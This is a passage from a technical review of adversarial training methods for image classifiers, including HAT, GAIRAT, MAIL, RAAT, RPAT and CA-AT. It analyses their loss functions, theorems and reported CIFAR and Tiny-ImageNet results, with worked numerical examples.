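Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli similarly argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary further from some images than the budget requires, and that clean images of other classes fall within this excess margin. To counter this, their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training examples that lie beyond the budget and gives them a different label.

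For a clean image $x$, the trainer first finds a perturbation $r$ with a TRADES attack. A second network, trained normally beforehand, then classifies $x + r$, and its answer becomes the altered label $\tilde{y}$. The helper example is $x + 2r$, which lies twice as far from the original image. The weights follow the gradient of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x + r)\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x + 2r), \tilde{y}\big),$$

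where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the helper example. The first two terms are those of TRADES and keep the output stable up to $x + r$. The last teaches the model to change its answer by $x + 2r$, so the boundary should settle between the two. For instance, if the normally trained network calls an attacked cat a dog, the model learns to treat the cat as a cat within the budget and as a dog at twice that distance.

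In the comparison that Wang and colleagues compiled for RAAT, HAT has 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than in their own PGD-AT runs and its AutoAttack accuracy is 1.3 points lower, although the training settings may differ.

Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, use the related term "helper adversarial examples" for examples obtained with little extra computation while generating the normal attack. Existing remedies for robust overfitting, such as early stopping, tend to reduce clean accuracy further. Hameed and Buesser report that adding helper examples to these remedies raises clean accuracy without compromising robust accuracy.

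### Giving vulnerable images more weight

The opposite view starts from networks' limited capacity. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out that networks such as ResNet-18 can fit the clean training images perfectly but hardly reach zero error on attacked ones within 100 epochs. They conclude that a network should not divide its capacity equally among all images. As PGD-AT proceeds, more and more training images withstand the attack, and the loss on these "guarded" images can outweigh the loss on the few that remain easy to flip. They attribute robust overfitting to this imbalance.

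Their method, GAIRAT, measures how close an image is to the boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to flip its label. If the count is $\kappa$ out of a maximum of $K$, the image's weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $\kappa$ grows. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the weight is 0.98 for an image that flips after three steps, 0.5 for one that flips after five, and 0.02 for one that flips after seven. An image that never flips has a weight of about 0.00005, so GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images that already resist the attack. Larger values of $\lambda$ make the weights more even.

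One update consists of four steps:

1. Run the full PGD attack on each image and count the steps at which the model still predicts the right class.
2. Convert the count into a weight with the formula above.
3. Divide the weights by their sum over the batch.
4. Multiply each attacked image's cross-entropy by its weight, and update the network to lower the total.

GAIRAT does not change the attack, as *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) also notes. Early in training, the step count means little because the model has not yet learned the classes, so GAIRAT starts by weighting all examples equally. In the ResNet-18 experiments, it did this for the first 30 of 100 epochs.

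Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue for an additional weight based on the number of attack steps needed to change the model's prediction, even though cross-entropy already gives a larger loss to images that the model gets wrong. Adversarial training teaches the model to prevent large losses under attack, so they argue that the size of the loss becomes a poor measure of which images matter, while the number of steps remains informative.

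A step count is still a coarse measure. It can take only eleven values for a ten-step attack, and it depends on the route the attack takes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replace it with a difference between probabilities. In its simplest form, the probabilistic margin is

$$\mathrm{PM}(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x),$$

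which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. The trainer can calculate it on the clean image or on the attacked image, and a third version compares the two outputs. The method, MAIL, converts the margin into a weight with

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - b)}},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls and $b$ is the margin at which it reaches one half. With $\gamma = 10$ and $b = 0$, a margin of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.12, and a margin of −0.2 gives 0.88. In one update, the trainer attacks the batch with PGD, calculates the margins, normalises the weights and lowers the weighted cross-entropy on the attacked images. As with GAIRAT, the weights are equal at first.

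Published clean accuracies for MAIL vary widely. The RAAT paper lists 60.74% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 but 46.50% with PreActResNet-18, a network of the same size. The first figure is about four points above the PGD-AT result for ResNet-18, and the second is about ten points below it. Because the networks are so similar, the gap probably comes from the training settings, and neither figure is good evidence about the effect of MAIL's weighting.

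### How far the two camps conflict

A trainer can both shorten the attack on an image and give its loss more weight. Several of the researchers behind FAT later developed GAIRAT and combined it with FAT as GAIR-FAT. They also trained PGD-AT and FAT themselves, so their comparison is fairer than the one in the FAT paper. The table shows medians over five runs on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-32-10, for the best model saved in each run. PGD+ is a stronger PGD attack with five random starts of 40 steps each.

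| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| FAT | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% |

When the best saved models are compared, FAT gains 2.2 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.7 points under PGD-20 and 5.1 points under PGD+. The original paper compared only the last saved models, so it did not show this loss. For those models, the rerun found a clean gain of 1.6 points and a loss of 0.3 points under PGD+. Choosing the best saved model instead of the last one improves PGD-AT's accuracy under both attacks, but most of FAT's improvement under PGD-20 disappears under the stronger PGD+.

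GAIRAT on its own improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy by a further 1.2 points. GAIR-FAT is the only method in the table that improves on PGD-AT in all three columns. However, all the attacks in this test are forms of PGD, which is also the attack used in training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues admit that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against other kinds of attack. In Wang and colleagues' figures for AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA all score below PGD-AT.

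The camps disagree more directly about misclassified images. MMA and FAT with $\tau = 0$ train on them without any attack, while GAIRAT gives them its highest weight because no attack steps are needed to make the model misclassify them. In the retraining experiment behind MART, misclassified images needed an attack, but a weak one was enough. This is evidence against MMA's rule, but not against using a milder attack on these images.

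In *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023) give a theoretical reason why neither treatment should suit every image. They study a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes, one more spread out and therefore harder than the other. Under their conditions, a larger budget for the harder class reduces errors in that class but increases errors in the easier one, because the boundary shifts towards the easier class. They also find that a normal attack on images with wrong labels harms the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They recommend perturbing these images in the direction that lowers the loss, which they call an anti-adversarial perturbation.

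An image may lie near the decision boundary because it is a hard example of its class or because its label is wrong. If this theory carries over to deep networks, it might be better to attack hard images strongly and mislabelled ones weakly or not at all. Neither a step count nor a probabilistic margin can distinguish the two cases. However, the theory sets budgets by class and by label error, so it does not directly test a rule based on distance to the boundary.

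### RAAT's boundary rule

Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) follows the first camp's approach but gives special treatment only to images very close to the boundary. Wang and colleagues call a correctly classified image a boundary sample if an attack with one tenth of the usual budget can change its predicted class. With the standard budget of 8/255, that attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.8/255, which is less than one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

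For each image, the trainer:

1. searches for a perturbation within 0.8/255 that makes the model wrong;
2. trains on that small perturbation, with the true label, if the search succeeds;
3. trains on a normal attack within 8/255 if it fails;
4. adds a consistency term, which is the other half of RAAT, before updating the weights.

MMA would move a boundary sample to the estimated boundary, while RAAT uses the same reduced budget for all boundary samples. The loss that implements RAAT checks only whether the model is wrong after the small attack. An image that the model misclassifies when clean will usually fail this check too, so it also receives the reduced perturbation, even though it does not meet the definition of a boundary sample.

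Wang and colleagues think that samples near the decision boundary, when attacked with the full perturbation, contain few patterns that the model can learn and apply to new images. Training on them would then add small, irregular regions to the decision boundary without making the model more robust on unseen images. A smaller perturbation should preserve such patterns. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the full method has 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, which are 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than PGD-AT. On WideResNet-28-10, its clean accuracy is almost the same as PGD-AT's. The full method also includes the consistency term, so these results don't isolate the effect of the boundary rule.

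### The diagnostic experiment

The rule is based on an experiment with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues trained a baseline for 100 epochs with PGD-AT, but left misclassified images clean, as in MMA. They then retrained the model with the attack on boundary samples either reduced to 0.8/255 or removed, and kept the attack on other correctly classified images unchanged. In separate runs, they weakened the attack on those other images in the same two ways.

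Varying the perturbation size for boundary samples barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images sharply reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that the model does not properly learn from full attacks on boundary samples, and that such attacks harm clean accuracy without improving robustness. They also say that changing the weights of boundary samples would have little effect on robustness, but the experiment varied only the perturbation size.

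It does not refute GAIRAT either, because the two methods define "near the boundary" differently. RAAT's threshold is 0.8/255, while a single PGD step in GAIRAT's ResNet-18 experiments is 2/255, so an image that flips within RAAT's threshold will usually flip on the first step. With $\lambda = 0$, GAIRAT also gives nearly full weight to images that take three steps to flip, a perturbation of up to 6/255. GAIRAT's claim could hold for this wider group even if the images within 0.8/255 contributed nothing.

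### How many boundary samples there are

If boundary samples make up only a small share of the training set, changing how the model trains on them would have little effect on robustness, whatever their role. Wang and colleagues do not report this share for their experiment. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe easily attacked images as "rare" late in training but also give no figure.

The results for MMA allow a rough estimate of how many images lie near the decision boundary. The PGD-AT model of Ding and colleagues classified 85.14% of clean test images correctly and 67.73% under attacks of 4/255, a difference of 17.4 points. If accuracy fell at an even rate over that range, an attack of 0.8/255, one fifth as large, would make the model misclassify about 3.5% of the test images that it had classified correctly when clean, measured as a share of the whole test set. About 82% would still be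 classified correctly, more than twenty times as many. The share among training images may differ, and it changes as the model learns, so this estimate indicates only the scale.

On that estimate, the experiment compared changing a few percent of the images with changing most of them. Removing the attack from the larger group comes close to normal training, which is known to give almost no robustness, so the sharp fall in that arm was to be expected.

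Boundary samples also need the largest increase in distance from the boundary to become robust. An image whose predicted label flips under a perturbation of 0.8/255 must end up at least ten times as far from the boundary to withstand an attack of 8/255. If full-strength training rarely achieves this, weakening the attack on such images would reduce robustness only slightly, even without any mismatch in how the model represents them. Attacking boundary samples during training could still affect robustness on other images, but a small group of samples has limited influence on those as well.

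One other measurement points to a much larger share. Ding and colleagues estimated the margins of 500 random training images after PGD-AT and found that 37.8% were below 0.05. However, they measured margins in the $\ell_2$ norm on a model trained with a budget of 2.5, about five times the $\ell_2$ budget in the RAAT experiments. They also set the margin of misclassified images to zero, so the 37.8% may include many images that were never boundary samples in RAAT's sense. MMA reduced the figure to 20.4%, which suggests that a smaller attack can move some of these images away from the boundary.

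A better test would weaken the attack on the same number of images, chosen at random from those that are not boundary samples. If robustness again barely changed, the small size of the group would be enough to explain the result. If robustness fell noticeably, the evidence that full attacks on boundary samples are unusually unhelpful would be stronger.

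## The view that a consistency penalty can recover accuracy

RAAT combines its boundary rule with a consistency penalty. Such penalties come from semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no labels. A trainer can still require, for example, that a photograph and its mirror image receive similar class probabilities. The KL term in TRADES is also a consistency penalty.

Researchers first added further consistency penalties to adversarial training to prevent robust overfitting, not to recover clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that these early methods improve the robustness of the best saved model only slightly and usually lower clean accuracy further. Later methods reportedly improve both. They differ mainly in which outputs they compare and whether they train those outputs to stay the same or to change in a set way.

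### Agreement with past predictions

Temporal Ensembling compares the model's output on an attacked image with an average of its own earlier outputs. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, arrived at it by studying how networks memorise wrong labels. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. PGD-AT failed to learn the labels, but TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy even under attack. A network therefore has enough capacity to memorise attacked images with random labels.

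Dong and colleagues argue that something similar causes robust overfitting. Cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of the true class towards one for every attacked image. If an image is near the decision boundary, its attacked version may be ambiguous. A fully confident label is then partly wrong, and the model can fit it only by memorising it.

To prevent this, the trainer keeps a running average $z(x)$ of the class probabilities for each training image and updates it once per epoch. As Hameed and Buesser set out the method, the update and the loss are

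$$z(x) \leftarrow \eta\, z(x) + (1-\eta)\, p(x), \qquad \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + w\,\big\|p(x') - \hat z(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets how slowly the average changes, $\hat z$ is the normalised average and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two classes and the average gives the true class a probability of 0.7. If the attacked output is 0.3, the penalty is 0.32 before weighting, and both terms of the loss push the output up. Once the output passes 0.7, the penalty starts to pull it back while the cross-entropy still pushes it towards one. The trainer switches the penalty on shortly before the first drop in the learning rate, because robust overfitting typically sets in after that drop.

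*Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) proposes a related method that uses a "teacher", a second network whose weights are an average of the first network's past weights. The penalty pulls the first network's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean version.

Temporal Ensembling limits overconfidence, and there is no strong reason to expect this to raise clean accuracy. In the figures Wang and colleagues compiled for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 56.45%, almost the same as in their own PGD-AT runs, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 26.30%, 1.3 points higher than in those runs. The gain appears to be in robustness only, though the training settings may differ.

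### Agreement between two attacked augmentations

Data augmentation means altering training images at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring them, so that the model sees more variety. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, found that a more diverse set of alterations than usual greatly reduces robust overfitting. They used AutoAugment, a set of alterations chosen by learning from data, together with Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. Their method, Consistency-AT, then adds a penalty that makes use of the altered copies. For each image, the trainer:

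1. draws two random augmentations, $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$;
2. runs a separate PGD attack on each, which gives the perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$;
3. averages the usual cross-entropy over the two attacked copies;
4. adds a penalty for any difference between the outputs on the two copies.

The complete loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(T_i(x)+\delta_i), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat p(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,\hat p(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big).$$

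JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their mean. The hat on $p$ marks an output sharpened by doubling the logits before the softmax. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, this raises the first probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Tack and colleagues sharpen the outputs because adversarially trained models tend to have low confidence.

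The argument for expecting a model to give the same output on two separately attacked copies of an image is that the wrong class an attack leads to depends on the image itself. A cat that looks somewhat like a dog should still do so after cropping. In 77.45% of successful attacks, the model predicted the wrong class to which it had given the highest probability on the clean image.

Tack and colleagues also tried the older penalty, which compares the augmented copies before any attack. All three models in the table are PreActResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment.

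| Training | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| PGD-AT with agreement on clean copies | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| PGD-AT with agreement on attacked copies | 86.45% | 56.38% |

A consistency penalty can have quite different effects depending on which outputs it compares. Penalizing disagreement between outputs on clean copies recovers the most clean accuracy, 2.6 points, but lowers robustness by 2.1 points. Penalizing disagreement on attacked copies raises clean accuracy and robustness by about one point each.

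### The share of the gain that comes from augmentation

The headline results for Consistency-AT compare it with baselines that used only random crops and flips, so they combine the effects of AutoAugment and the penalty. For fully trained models on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-100 rises from 44.86% to 56.38%. AutoAugment alone accounts for 10.3 of these 11.5 points, and the penalty adds the remaining 1.2. Clean accuracy rises by 1.9 points, from 84.57% to 86.45%, and slightly more than half of that gain comes from the penalty. The standard deviation of clean accuracy over five runs was 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the penalty's one-point contribution is probably real.

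Much of the robustness gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. When the best saved models are compared, Consistency-AT improves on PGD-AT by 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.4 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises by 4.5 points, from 57.10% to 61.62%, but accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changes. Adding the method to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points.

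Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, later reran the method with only crops and flips and measured smaller gains in clean accuracy over PGD-AT, 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. They also used ResNet-18 and a shorter schedule, so the missing AutoAugment may not be the only reason the gains were smaller.

The choice of divergence also affects robustness. When Tack and colleagues replaced JS with the KL divergence in a TRADES model, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with no penalty under PGD-100, but 3.1 points lower under AutoAttack. The model's average confidence on clean images was 0.37, compared with more than 0.56 for the other versions, and the researchers suspect that this low confidence made it vulnerable.

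### Change in proportion to the perturbation

All the penalties above are meant to keep outputs the same. Wang and Liu think that adversarial training already does too much of this. In their view, a model that learns to treat perturbations as noise ignores information that could help it place the decision boundary. Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), instead trains the model so that its logits change steadily as the perturbation grows.

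The trainer runs a normal PGD attack to get $x'$ and then forms an image part of the way between the clean and the attacked one, $\tilde x = x + \alpha(x' - x)$. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{z(\tilde x) - z(x)}{\alpha},\; \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $z$ now stands for the vector of logits and MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between corresponding entries. The two fractions are the rates at which the logits change before and after the intermediate image. The default settings are $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so $\tilde x$ is the midpoint.

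For example, a logit might fall from 4 on the clean image to 1 on the attacked image. If it is 2.5 at the midpoint, it changes by −1.5 over each half of the path, or −3 after division by 0.5. The two rates are equal, so the penalty for this logit is zero. If the logit is still 3.8 at the midpoint, the scaled changes are −0.4 and −5.6, and the squared gap is $5.2^2 = 27.04$. RPAT discourages this second pattern, in which the output hardly changes over the first half of the perturbation and then changes abruptly.

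However, a logit that stays at 4 on all three images also incurs no penalty, because both rates are zero. The penalty penalizes departures from a straight path between the clean and attacked outputs, but it does not require any change along that path. This fits poorly with the idea that the model's outputs change too little under attack. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the squared gap is 16 times the squared distance between the midpoint logit and the average of its two end values.

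### Whether failed defences show over-learning

Wang and Liu base their view on a diagnostic experiment with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. For each test image, they measured the mean squared difference between the logits before and after a perturbation. They then compared the images the model still classified correctly after the perturbation with those it got wrong.

After normal training, random noise moved the logits more on the failures than on the successes. This difference was smaller when the model had trained on random noise. After PGD-AT, with PGD-20 as the attack, the logits instead moved less on the failures. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with other networks.

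They conclude that adversarial training has over-learned the images where the defence fails. The model's outputs are already more stable on these images than on the others, so making them even more stable should not help. They blame the excessive stability for leaving the decision boundary too close to these images.

But the measurement would look the same if the failures had started closer to the decision boundary. Suppose the true class leads its nearest rival by 5 on one image and the attack reduces the lead by 4, so the defence holds. On another image the lead is only 1 and the attack reduces it by 2, so the defence fails even though the lead fell by half as much. If two images start with the same lead, the one where the defence fails must lose more of it. Failures can therefore show less logit movement overall only if they start with smaller leads, or if the successes have more movement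 that leaves the lead unchanged, as when all their logits fall together.

Wang and Liu sorted images by whether the model classified the perturbed version correctly, so the failures include images that the model already misclassified when clean. The PGD-AT model in their main experiments has 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under PGD-20. That implies about 4,940 failures among 10,000 test images, and roughly 1,710 of these, or 35%, are errors on clean images.

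The simpler explanation still has to account for the opposite pattern under random noise. Because this noise has no particular direction, it may cause errors mainly where the logits are unusually sensitive. PGD pushes every image towards the boundary, so the initial lead may matter more under PGD. The experiment does not test this possibility.

Wang and Liu agree that the boundary lies closer to the failures, but they would need to show that too much stability is the cause. They could follow individual images through training to see whether their logits become more stable before their leads shrink. A gain from RPAT is not enough evidence, because its penalty applies to successes and failures alike and does not discourage stability.

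### The assumptions behind RPAT's theorems

Two theorems support the claim that RPAT makes the decision boundary smoother. Both assume that the logits change in exact proportion to the perturbation at every point between the clean and the attacked image. The first theorem's conclusion, that the logits have no curvature in the direction of the perturbation, does little more than restate this assumption.

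The second claim is that the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value, stays nearly constant along the perturbation. The Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest possible rate of change of the logits, is then at most the steepest slope at the clean images plus a small amount $\gamma$. The proof cancels the perturbation from both sides of an equation. This is valid if the equation holds for perturbations in every direction, but a straight path to one attacked image fixes only the slope along that path. The bound also doesn't require the slope at the clean images to be small, so a network could satisfy it and still be very sensitive.

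Training meets the assumption only loosely, because it lowers the penalty without bringing it to zero and, with $\alpha = 0.5$, checks only one point on the path. A logit could go from 4 to 3.9 at the first quarter, 2.5 at the midpoint, 1.1 at the third quarter and 1 at the end. The penalty would be zero even though nearly all the change happens in the middle half of the path. Choosing $\alpha$ at random would catch such cases, but when Wang and Liu tried this, they found no reason to stop using the midpoint.

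The proofs also use second derivatives, which are uninformative for most ResNets because their ReLU activations make the trained network piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, with or without RPAT, and it bends only at the joins between linear pieces. The penalty may still reduce this bending, but the theorems do not cover that effect.

### RPAT's gains over its base methods

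The penalty is a separate loss term, so researchers can add it to other methods. Wang and Liu added it to four, using ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the resulting change in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The mean score is the plain average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

| Dataset | Base method | Clean | AutoAttack | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
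| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | +0.28 | +1.26 | +0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | −2.49 | +0.33 | −1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | +0.70 | +1.26 | +0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | +1.66 | −0.14 | +0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | +2.11 | +0.54 | +1.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | +0.89 | +0.34 | +0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | +1.80 | +0.92 | +1.36 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-AT | +1.36 | +0.70 | +1.03 |
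| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | +2.02 | +0.32 | +1.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MART | +2.06 | +0.61 | +1.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Consistency-AT | +3.20 | +1.24 | +2.22 |

The mean score rises in 11 of the 12 cases. It also rises in all 12 cases under the $\ell_2$ norm, by 0.05 to 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, most of the improvement is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean gain over PGD-AT is only 0.28 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs and a small part of the ten points lost to adversarial training.

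The exception is MART on CIFAR-10, whose mean score falls from 62.3 to 61.2. Its clean accuracy drops from 77.93% to 75.44%, far more than the 0.26-point standard deviation that Wang and colleagues give for the same MART baseline. An unlucky choice of saved model does not explain the drop either, since the last model's mean score is only 61.6. Wang and Liu do not explain the result. MART already has a heavily weighted KL penalty, so the two penalties may interfere, but TRADES has one as well and did not get worse.

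The exact form of the penalty seems to matter little. Replacing the squared error with KL, JS or cosine similarity made no large difference on CIFAR-10, and neither did replacing the logits with the outputs of the second- or third-to-last layer.

### Agreement on a blend: the DICAR term

RAAT's penalty borrows from Consistency-AT the use of two augmentations and from an earlier semi-supervised method the idea of blending images. Its name is Domain Interpolation Consistency Adversarial Regularization, or DICAR. The trainer makes two augmentations of an image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, and attacks each to get $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$. The penalty is

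$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\mu \dot x' + (1-\mu)\ddot x'\big)\;\Big\|\;\mu\, p(\dot x) + (1-\mu)\, p(\ddot x)\Big),$$

where the blending weight $\mu$ is a random number between 0 and 1, most often near one of the ends. The first argument is the model's output on a blend of the two attacked images, such as a cropped cat and its mirror image laid over each other. The second is the same blend of the outputs on the two clean images. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean copy and 0.7 on the other, an equal blend of the attacked copies should give 0.8. RAAT applies the penalty only to images that the model classifies correctly when clean.

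Wang and colleagues present DICAR as a way to make the model's internal response follow changes in its input, which is almost the same aim as RPAT's. But DICAR's formula compares an attacked blend with clean outputs, so it penalises any effect of the attack on the class probabilities, which makes it closer to TRADES than to RPAT. Its test is also weaker than the one in TRADES, because blending dilutes the attack. If one perturbation raises a pixel value by 8 and the other lowers it by 8, an equal blend has no perturbation at that pixel.

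### The assumptions behind DICAR's theorems

The first of the two theorems behind DICAR is a general argument that consistency penalties can close the gap between clean and robust accuracy. It uses a simple data model from Schmidt and colleagues, in which the points in each of two classes are normally distributed around a centre, and the two centres are on opposite sides of the origin. In this model, a linear classifier can reach 1% error on clean data with a single labelled example, but robustness requires about $\sqrt d / \log d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Alayrac and colleagues showed that unlabelled examples can make up for the missing labels if their number is proportional to $\sqrt d$. A first classifier assigns labels to them, and averaging the examples then gives a better estimate of the class centres.

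Wang and colleagues apply this result to consistency regularisation, but to keep comparisons fair, RAAT uses augmented copies of the training images instead of unlabelled data. Averaging works in the theorem because each new example has its own random noise, which tends to cancel out. A mirrored copy of a training image repeats the original's noise, so it cannot replace an independent example. The theorem also does not cover the DICAR penalty or deep networks.

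The second theorem does describe DICAR, but only as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero. The attacked images then become identical to the clean augmentations, and the penalty reduces to the one in the earlier semi-supervised method. With squared error as the measure of difference, it equals approximately

$$\left(\sum_{k=2}^{K} \frac{(1-\mu) - (1-\mu)^k}{k!}\, D_k\right)^2,$$

where $D_k$ is the $k$-th derivative of the model's output in the direction from one augmentation to the other, multiplied by the $k$-th power of the distance between them. Wang and colleagues say that DICAR therefore regularises derivatives of all orders. The sum begins at the second derivative, though, so a steep but straight change in output costs nothing. And since the attack has vanished from the formula, it cannot show what the penalty does at 8/255.

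The theorem also requires the difference between the inputs to have an $\ell_2$ length below one, so that the neglected terms vanish. Its statement defines this difference as the adversarial perturbation, but the proof needs the difference between the two augmentations, which does not shrink with the perturbation budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so the typical difference per value must be less than about 0.018, or five steps on the 0 to 255 scale, to keep the length below one. Mirroring a photograph or shifting it by a few pixels usually changes its values by much more.

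### What each half of RAAT contributes

Little about practical training follows from the theorems, so the case for DICAR rests on experiments. Wang and colleagues tested the two halves of RAAT separately on CIFAR-10 and report that the smaller perturbation for boundary samples and the DICAR term each improve both clean accuracy and robustness. They plot the results without giving the values, so the size of each contribution is unclear. Together, the two add only 0.8 points of clean accuracy to PGD-AT on ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs. If each contributed about half of that gain, three runs would barely be enough to distinguish either contribution from chance.

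Comparing RAAT with Consistency-AT gives some idea of what RAAT adds to an existing consistency penalty. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT's accuracy is 0.3 points higher on clean images and 0.2 points higher under AutoAttack, which is about the variation between runs. With WideResNet-28-10, the differences grow to 0.6 and 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, RAAT's clean accuracy is about one point lower, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is almost the same.

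## The view that clean and adversarial learning interfere inside one network

A network trained with a consistency penalty still uses the same weights for clean and attacked images. Some researchers think this sharing lowers clean accuracy because the two kinds of image require different things from the network, so learning from one undoes part of what it has learned from the other. Some of them blame the shared weights or the shared statistics that the network uses to normalise its activations, and others blame the shared labels.

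### Gradient conflict

Two losses conflict when their gradients with respect to the network's weights, $g_1$ and $g_2$, satisfy $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, because a small gradient descent step on one loss then raises the other. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

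A common practice is to train on a weighted sum of the clean loss and the adversarial loss, $\lambda L_a + (1-\lambda) L_c$. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this cannot reach the best available combinations of clean and robust accuracy, mainly because the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ conflict.

But the gradients also conflict when such training works as intended. Once the weighted sum reaches a minimum, its total gradient is zero, so $\lambda g_a = -(1-\lambda) g_c$. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, and no small change to the weights can lower both losses. Strong conflict late in training may therefore mean only that the model has reached a compromise between two goals. To show that conflict lowers accuracy, researchers would have to remove it and establish that its removal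 raised accuracy.

### Projecting the adversarial gradient

Xue and colleagues measure conflict with

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1 - \phi),$$

where $\phi$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Their method, CA-AT, replaces the fixed weight $\lambda$ with a target similarity $\gamma$, usually 0.8 or 0.9. For each batch, the trainer:

1. attacks the images with PGD and computes the clean and the adversarial loss;
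2. computes the two gradients and their similarity $\phi$;
3. follows $g_c$ alone if $\phi > \gamma$;
4. otherwise follows

$$g_* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; g_c.$$

The formula adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to raise the result's similarity to the clean gradient to $\gamma$. Suppose a network has only two weights, with $g_c = (5, 0)$ and $g_a = (-3, 4)$. Both gradients have length 5, their similarity is −0.6, and $\mu$ is 40. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the fraction in the formula equals 1.67, so $g_* = (-3, 4) + 1.67 \times (5, 0) = (5.33, 4)$. This vector has length 6.67 and a similarity of 0.8 to $g_c$.

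A small step against $g_*$ lowers the clean loss but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged, because $g_* \cdot g_a = -16 + 16 = 0$. The plain average of the two gradients is $(1, 2)$, and a step against it would lower both losses equally. At any similarity below −0.6, CA-AT with $\gamma = 0.8$ raises the adversarial loss. When the gradients agree closely, it does not use the adversarial gradient. The rule therefore favours clean accuracy at both extremes, and Xue and colleagues say that they give clean accuracy priority.

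The CA-AT paper motivates its method with the case $g_a = -g_c$, in which the average of the two gradients is zero and training stops. It says that CA-AT avoids this, but in this case $\phi = -1$ and the gradients have equal length, so the fraction in the CA-AT formula equals 1 and $g_* = g_a + g_c$ is also zero.

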